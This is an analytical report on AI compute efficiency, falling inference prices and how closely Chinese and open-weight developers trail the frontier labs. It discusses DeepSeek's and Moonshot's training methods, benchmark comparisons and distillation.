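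The table shows the savings that Gundlach and colleagues calculated at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. Because the savings multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
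| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes together | 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. If the largest Transformer in the experiments trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the table. A small error in either exponent would change the figure of 352 considerably. However, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25%. The Chinchilla figure of 3.7 assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule. DeepMind's Gopher could have saved only about half its compute with a better balance of model size and training data, even though it was a much larger run, so 3.7 is probably too high for at least some models.

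If the pattern is right, developers with large compute budgets gained more from the same published ideas. For a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, compared with 3,360-fold at the scale in the table. On average, each tenfold increase in compute made the reduction about 2.3 times as large. By 2023, a tenfold lead in compute therefore gave the same advantage as a 23-fold lead would have given with the old methods.

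Large budgets may also help developers find such methods. A design that saves a lot of compute at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing design, so a developer that can afford only small experiments might reject it.

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress therefore comes from using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same design. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs of the same size, but doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary Transformers. The efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows only because the models are getting bigger.

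It is less clear how much this favours the biggest spenders today. Every serious developer already uses Transformers and knows about Chinchilla, and the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP is small compared with the range Gundlach and colleagues studied. They did not test reinforcement learning or any other method introduced after 2023. Those methods may also save more compute at larger scale, but there is no evidence of that yet.

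Estimates of progress are lower still when researchers hold more things fixed. Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that methods improve by only about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data are fixed. This excludes any gain from a better balance between the two.

### What an eight-month delay is worth

A developer that arrives later can use better methods, so a delay partly makes up for a smaller budget. If the catch-up rate is r times a year, then:

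compute saved = r^(months of delay / 12)

For a developer eight months behind, the exponent is two-thirds. The table also shows how long a developer would have to wait to reach the leader's level with a tenth of the compute.

| Catch-up rate, per year | Compute saved after eight months | Delay that covers a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 3.3 times | 15 months |
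| 10 times | 4.6 times | 12 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 15 times | 7 months |

Covering a tenfold gap in eight months requires a catch-up rate of at least 10^(12/8), or about 32 times a year. A fivefold gap requires 11 times a year and a twofold gap only 2.8. Of MIRI's two headline figures, 16 is too slow to cover the tenfold gap and 57 is more than enough. At the more plausible rates of 10 to 25, eight months of better methods covers a gap of roughly five to nine times. A developer that closes a larger gap in that time has some other advantage, such as unusually efficient methods or access to a stronger model for distillation.

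This calculation compares the follower's compute now with the leader's compute when it reached the same level. Comparing both developers' compute today would overstate the gap. If the leader's training runs grow 4.4-fold a year, the long-run average, they were 2.7 times smaller eight months ago. A developer with a tenth of the leader's present compute then has to make up a gap of 3.7 times, which requires a catch-up rate of about 7-fold a year.

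Even a high catch-up rate doesn't bring the follower level with the leader, because the leader can use the new methods too. If both budgets grow equally fast and both developers have the same methods, the follower stays the same number of months behind. To close the gap, the follower's compute must grow faster than the leader's, or its methods must be better. The calculation also covers only the final training run, not the rest of a developer's research compute.

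### The price of using a model

The prices customers pay have fallen at a similar speed. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In January 2025, a reasoning model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about 0.04 cents, which Roodman and Bye calculate as a 725-fold fall. This is an extreme case, since at the average rate the price would have fallen less than 50-fold in the same time. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics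 and 7- to 10-fold for games.

Other researchers have found slower falls:

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a benchmark at a given level of performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | 71%, or 3.4-fold |
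| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | 40%, or 1.7-fold |

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices, with a main period from January 2025 to July 2026. Its result is an average across the market, including expensive models that few careful buyers would choose for an easy task, whereas Roodman followed only the cheapest option. Zhu also measured the price per token, which misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens, and had too little data on tokens per task to test the 13-fold figure.

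Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the figure at 14% when every model counts equally. Capability gets cheaper mainly because developers release better models at similar prices. The fall is also uneven. Half of the total fall Zhu measured came in two months, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

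Zhu also found that estimates of how fast capability gets cheaper can depend on which benchmarks are included. Removing six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998, but it made the estimated fall in price much slower under two of the three statistical methods. These rates, like estimates of the catch-up rate, depend on the distances between models' scores as well as their order.

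The price of using a model is a poor guide to the cost of training one. The price depends on the number of tokens in an answer, the compute needed for each token, the cost of that compute and the seller's profit or loss, all of which can change while the cost of training stays the same. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of better methods. They looked only at open-weight models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. With these adjustments, the estimated annual fall in the price of a given level of capability shrank from between 5- and 10-fold to about 3-fold.

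Profit margins may explain part of the fastest price falls. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which disappears when competitors arrive. A company that sells below cost to win customers would also make capability look cheaper to provide than it is.

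Training costs and prices can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer can train a small model on extra text, which raises the training cost but makes the model cheaper to run. Alibaba trained the newer of the two Qwen models with about a tenth of the compute used for the older one, but the newer model costs more to use because its price per token is similar and it writes much longer answers.

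## How close have developers with smaller budgets come?

Since early 2025, the best developers with a fraction of the leaders' compute have mostly been three to eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Figures for other small developers are rougher. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, but that equipment lasts for years, whereas OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025 alone. Moonshot's spending can be roughly estimated from the training compute of Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed, a run of that size costs between $7 million and $33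 million. If Moonshot's research compute cost four to ten times as much as the final run, as at the companies they studied, it cost between about $30 million and $330 million. Mistral, the leading French developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, but that money has to pay for staff and buildings as well as chips.

Developers with small budgets have had very different results. In May 2025, Mistral's Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's capability index, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 142, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147. (Medium 3, unlike the other two, was not a reasoning model.)

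### How DeepSeek-V3 and R1 saved compute

DeepSeek published the methods behind its two best-known models, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, so outsiders can see where the savings came from.

The largest efficiency gain comes from a design called mixture of experts. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 splits most of its feed-forward layers into 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that processes every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and activates the top eight, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the others would learn little and the chips that hold them would sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly raises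 the scores of underused experts after each training step and lowers those of overused ones.

DeepSeek measured the saving on V2, the previous model in the series. Training V2 took 172,800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, 42.5% fewer than the 300,600 for an older DeepSeek model that used all of its 67 billion parameters for every token. V2 was also the better model. It has 21 billion active parameters, so it needs about 69% less arithmetic per token than the older model. The saving in chip time was smaller, probably because chips that hold different experts have to send each other data.

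Another method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. As a model writes, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel, and each would normally need a key and a value of 128 numbers. MLA stores one compressed set instead and works out the rest when needed:

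ordinary attention: 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer

MLA: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer

The 64 extra numbers record the token's position. For a document of 100,000 tokens, with 61 layers and two bytes per number, the memory needed falls from about 400 gigabytes to 7, and one H800 chip has 80. Many developers already used simpler ways to shrink this memory, so the practical gain was smaller than 57-fold. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93.3% less memory than its older 67-billion-parameter model, partly because V2 also stored each number in fewer bits. MLA helps little with pretraining, which doesn't need this store. It helps more with inference and with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes large numbers of answers.

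DeepSeek-V3 also saved chip time by doing most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, only 4% more than V2, although it has 76% more active parameters. Each chip-hour therefore did about 1.7 times as much work. The 8-bit arithmetic and better scheduling of traffic between chips each explain part of that gain.

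To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. Training then reinforces whatever did better than predicted. GRPO does without the second model. It generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the group's average:

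advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose the model answers a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

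DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $294,000, again excluding earlier experiments.

### Cheaper attention in newer models

Later models save more compute on long documents. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, has a small component that scores all the earlier tokens using little compute, and the main attention step then processes only the 2,048 with the highest scores. In a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 2%. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, as saying that Chinese developers' attention methods have made these calculations simpler by an order of magnitude.

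*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, to make repeated reading of the same long text cheaper. This helps AI agents, which may reread the same code hundreds of times. Outside peak hours, a million tokens of new text cost $0.15, while a million tokens already processed and stored cost $0.003, a fiftieth as much. The equivalent discount for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was tenfold. Prices don't show costs directly, but DeepSeek's discount would be hard to sustain without storing processed text compactly. *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the model cut the use of fast chip memory to a quarter and of disk storage to an eighth, but still tends to make things up when used as an agent.

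Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. Of the 93 attention layers listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a store that grows with the text. The other 24 use a version of MLA. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reports Moonshot's statement that the design cuts the memory needed by up to 75%, which fits the 74% of layers that use Kimi Delta Attention.

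### The record from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scored about 143. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

By the end of May, DeepSeek's update to R1 had matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older and had used about eight times the training compute. Even at a catch-up rate of 25 times a year, three months of better methods would save only a little over half the compute. DeepSeek must have had some further advantage, unless the estimate for Claude is much too high. (Epoch AI's label for it allows a tenfold error.)

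The table uses scores from Epoch AI to compare six Chinese models with the best closed model generally available by the end of the same month.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Best closed model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | o3 | 147.3 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 7.9 |
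| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Feb 2026 | No estimate | 146.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | No estimate | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 7.8 |

The gap did not shrink over this period, but the Chinese models kept pace with little growth in training compute. In the year from the first R1 to Kimi K2.5, the score rose by nine points while compute rose by 45%. Better methods and data must explain most of the rise in score. The compute figures probably understate the growth, because Epoch AI lists the same compute for three successive versions of Z.ai's GLM-4 series, as if the later training had used none.

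DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearest case of a small run nearly matching a large one. It scored one point less than xAI's Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and used about 120 times as much compute. That gap in compute reflects xAI's inefficiency as much as DeepSeek's methods, since GPT-5 beat both models with far less compute than Grok 4.

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models Moonshot tested. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, within three points of Fable 5, at about a fifth of the cost. By August, Moonshot's best model was level with Google's on Epoch AI's index, about five points below the top score.

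K3's design allows a rough estimate of its training compute. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or about 50 billion parameters, and the parts that process every token could double that. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, roughly what the figure for K2.5 implies, the run took between 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be 1–2% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later. The token count is a guess, but K3 would still be far below GPT-6 Astra with three times as much text.

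Other Chinese developers were close behind Moonshot. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in the summer. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, a fifth as many as K3. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that the model beat K3 and GLM-5.3 on several coding and agent benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some. According to Franzen, early outside tests suggested that it was good value for money but not clearly ahead. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released an update in October that it said was faster and gave shorter answers.

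Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in the same month. It was stronger at coding and financial research, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Published estimates of these models' lag range from two months to more than eight. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons mostly involve the same developers today, but they did not in 2023, when Meta's open-weight models were among the best.

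*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in a similar analysis from October 2025. A Mozilla report also found a four-month lag, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

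#### How to define a match

A follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier frontier model, so researchers measuring the gap must decide what counts as a match. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options: measure from the next frontier model above the follower's score, measure from the next one below it, or fit smooth trends to both groups and compare the trends.

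Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, was roughly five to seven months behind the frontier, depending on how the lag is measured. The closest frontier model above it, Gemini 3 Pro, was five months older. The closest one below it, GPT-5 Pro, scored about 150 and was more than six months older. K2.6 was 7.8 points behind the frontier, or nearly seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

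All three results are longer than Edwards and Emberson's four-month average. Their average gap of eight points also suggests a longer lag, since they compare it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore probably near the low end of what their data support. The scores are also imprecise. K2.6's error range, 148.4 to 159.3, covers almost the whole gap.

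Raschka measures how long an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had already reached. Closed models released later don't lengthen that lag, but they do affect a comparison with the current leader. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that in December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis' index.

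#### Which tests to use

The choice of benchmarks can change the answer even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier. On its own benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found Z.ai's June model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

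| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in published software | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | Not tested | 79% |
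| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language, not public | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 39% | 71% |

Scores on the familiar public tests at the top of the table are close partly because nobody can score above 100%. The gaps are much larger on the two tests with private questions and on the hacking challenges. Developers may have tuned their models for the public tests, or the harder tests may leave more room for a better model to score higher. The hacking challenges are public, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

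CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but its methods were fairly careful. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores, reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA, and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. CAISI combines the results into a rating in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high.

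#### What the 2.7% gap means

Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report* made the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) summarises the result as near parity, with the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one. In the previous edition, the equivalent figure came from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings, which are around 1,500 for the leading models.

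If the 2026 figure has the same basis, 2.7% is about 40 rating points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But the percentage is as uninformative here as on Epoch AI's index, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Many voters also ask easy questions that both models answer well. The figure shows that ordinary users often wouldn't notice the difference, but it is little help in estimating how many months of research separate the models. The gap was 1.7% in the previous edition, so it had grown on this measure.

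#### SemiAnalysis' comparison by era

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis argued that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history of language models, since each set suits the models of its time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided language models into three eras: early scaling (2022–2024), reasoning, and agents. They chose leading models and suitable benchmarks for each era, and ran most of the tests themselves under the conditions in place when the models came out. They first compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

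Research has found that the capability gap between leading developers and the others moves in cycles. A leading developer jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and catch up. In each new era, open-weight models matched the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

The time taken to match the first model of each era measures how fast a breakthrough spreads, not how far a developer is behind the current frontier. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, in September 2024, and Epoch AI gives it a score of about 137. DeepSeek's R1 beat that score four months later, but OpenAI had by then released the full o1, which still scored slightly higher than R1's May update. A developer can match the first model of each era sooner and sooner while staying just as far behind the newest one. Three eras also allow only two comparisons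 of speed, and the result depends on the start date chosen for each.

### Is efficiency closing the gap?

Osmonbekov writes that American export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips from Chinese developers, so they had to find cheaper methods, while American developers could simply use more compute. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, says that in the work it tracks, Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. American models are still better at the most complex tasks. Cloutier and colleagues note that hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

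CAISI's evaluations also show that DeepSeek has become more competitive on cost. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found that they cost more and performed worse than American models. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

To close the capability gap, though, smaller developers have to improve their methods faster than the leaders do. Moonshot's own figures don't suggest that they have. It says K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. The usual estimate is that pretraining becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year, so Moonshot improved at about the normal pace. Moonshot also relied on scale, since K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.

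*Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reasons to expect this. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes compute, and the companies with the most compute developed scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also adopt anything that DeepSeek publishes. A shortage of compute does encourage developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, and a small developer loses less when an experiment fails. But Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it called the evidence limited.

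The same essay quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," though he would have more reason than most to claim that it is narrowing. The PortBench results support Tang on difficult new software tasks. GLM-5.2 scored no better in June 2026 than V4 Pro had in April, and both scored well below the 60% achieved by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. On Artificial Analysis' index, the gap to the best closed model grew from three points for K3 to 11 or 12 for K3.1 Pro, though changes to the index could explain part of the increase.

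The gap in hacking had also been large, but recent tests suggest it has narrowed. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's joint tests with the UK AI Security Institute. In December 2026 the UK institute found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Each successful attack cost about $42.

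On broad tests, the evidence fits a roughly steady lag of about half a year better than a closing or widening gap. Whether the lag stays steady may depend more on access to chips than on money. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it sold shares in January 2026. It can now raise far more than it could when it trained its earlier models, but the export controls still limit which chips it can buy.

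## How much of the catching up rests on what the leaders spent?

Smaller developers may be able to spend less partly because they benefit from what the leaders spent. A leader pays for the experiments that show which ideas work, including the many that fail. A follower can concentrate on the ideas that succeeded and train its own model on the leader's model's answers. Research compute costs several times as much as final training runs, so a follower that skipped just half of the experiments could save more than the final runs cost.

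In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the leaders.

### Inventing better methods

Small developers invent useful methods, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and its cheaper form of reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI sees no reason to think they do so faster than the leaders, who can afford more experiments and higher salaries. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

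The leaders' past inventions, such as reasoning models, are weaker evidence than they seem that invention takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ideas may not have needed much compute to find. Invention is the only one of the three routes that could put smaller developers ahead, but there is little sign that it gives them an advantage.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Copying can be quick even when the leader reveals little. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design, but DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture or training method until the day RoseTTAFold came out. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with about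 90% for AlphaFold 2.

It is unclear whether the copy, RoseTTAFold, took less compute to train than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2, based on 64 Nvidia V100 chips running for four weeks. That estimate matches the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed, but the chip also has special circuits, called tensor cores, with about four times the peak speed. If the team used them, the same assumptions would give nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or twice as much as AlphaFold 2.

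Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several developers released their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. The basic method was simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a version of the model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

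The leaders also copy. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic, itself a leader, reproduced OpenAI's approach about two weeks after the o1 announcement. Leading developers read the papers that smaller ones publish, and researchers move between companies in both directions, taking their knowledge with them. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that a valuable trade secret about training can be as short as a single sentence. Some knowledge is also stolen. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.

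Economists have measured how much one firm's research helps others, though not in AI. The best-known study is *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen. A competitor's research can give a firm ideas to build on, but it can also take away the firm's customers. The study separated these effects by distinguishing firms that patent in similar fields from firms that sell in similar markets. The benefit from shared ideas was larger than the harm from lost sales, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. Smaller firms' research benefited others less because these firms tended to work in technological niches.

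Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase, which is far beyond what such data can support, the firm's value would multiply by 1.6 to 2. Market value can't be converted into compute, but an effect of this size looks too small to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

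Evidence from AI itself is harder to interpret. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that developers improve more in categories where they trail competitors, while keeping their particular strengths. Copying would produce that pattern, but so would working harder on one's weaknesses.

Copying a new method also takes time. Even a developer that understood it on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of research. Copying probably helps them keep competing without doing much to shrink a tenfold gap.

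### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation is the route most likely to favour followers, since only a developer with a weaker model has much to learn from a stronger one. The word has two meanings, as RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* explains. In the original, technical sense, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to the possible next tokens:

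loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. In ordinary pretraining, p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. A teacher might instead give 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and almost nothing to "car". The student learns from this that "dog" would also have been a reasonable choice, which it could not learn from the one token in the original text.

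Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal all of these probabilities, so outsiders use distillation in the looser sense. They collect a stronger model's answers and train a weaker model to predict them. The datasets of these answers grew from about 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The resulting models show how much a student can learn this way.

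| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, which is harder, so how well a small model can imitate a large one depends on the task.

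The training itself took very little compute. One pass over 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or between 600 and 1,400 H800 chip-hours at the utilisation Denain and Wu assumed. Turning V3 into R1 had taken 147,000 chip-hours. Passing on the ability to reason took about 1% as much chip time as creating it, or a few per cent with several passes. Generating and filtering the examples took further resources.

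The compute saved by distillation also depends on the test. Epoch AI compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones and found that an ordinary model would need several times the pretraining compute to match a distilled one on GPQA, and hundreds of times or more on MATH. The best evidence for a wider range of abilities comes from Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens. Since the two models are the same size, Olmo 3 also used about a sixth of the pretraining compute.

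Distillation accounts for only part of that sixfold saving, because the team also improved its data and training methods. Epoch AI describes Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap with them. Even Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, beat Qwen3 32B on just seven of 16 benchmarks and trailed it by ten points on GPQA.

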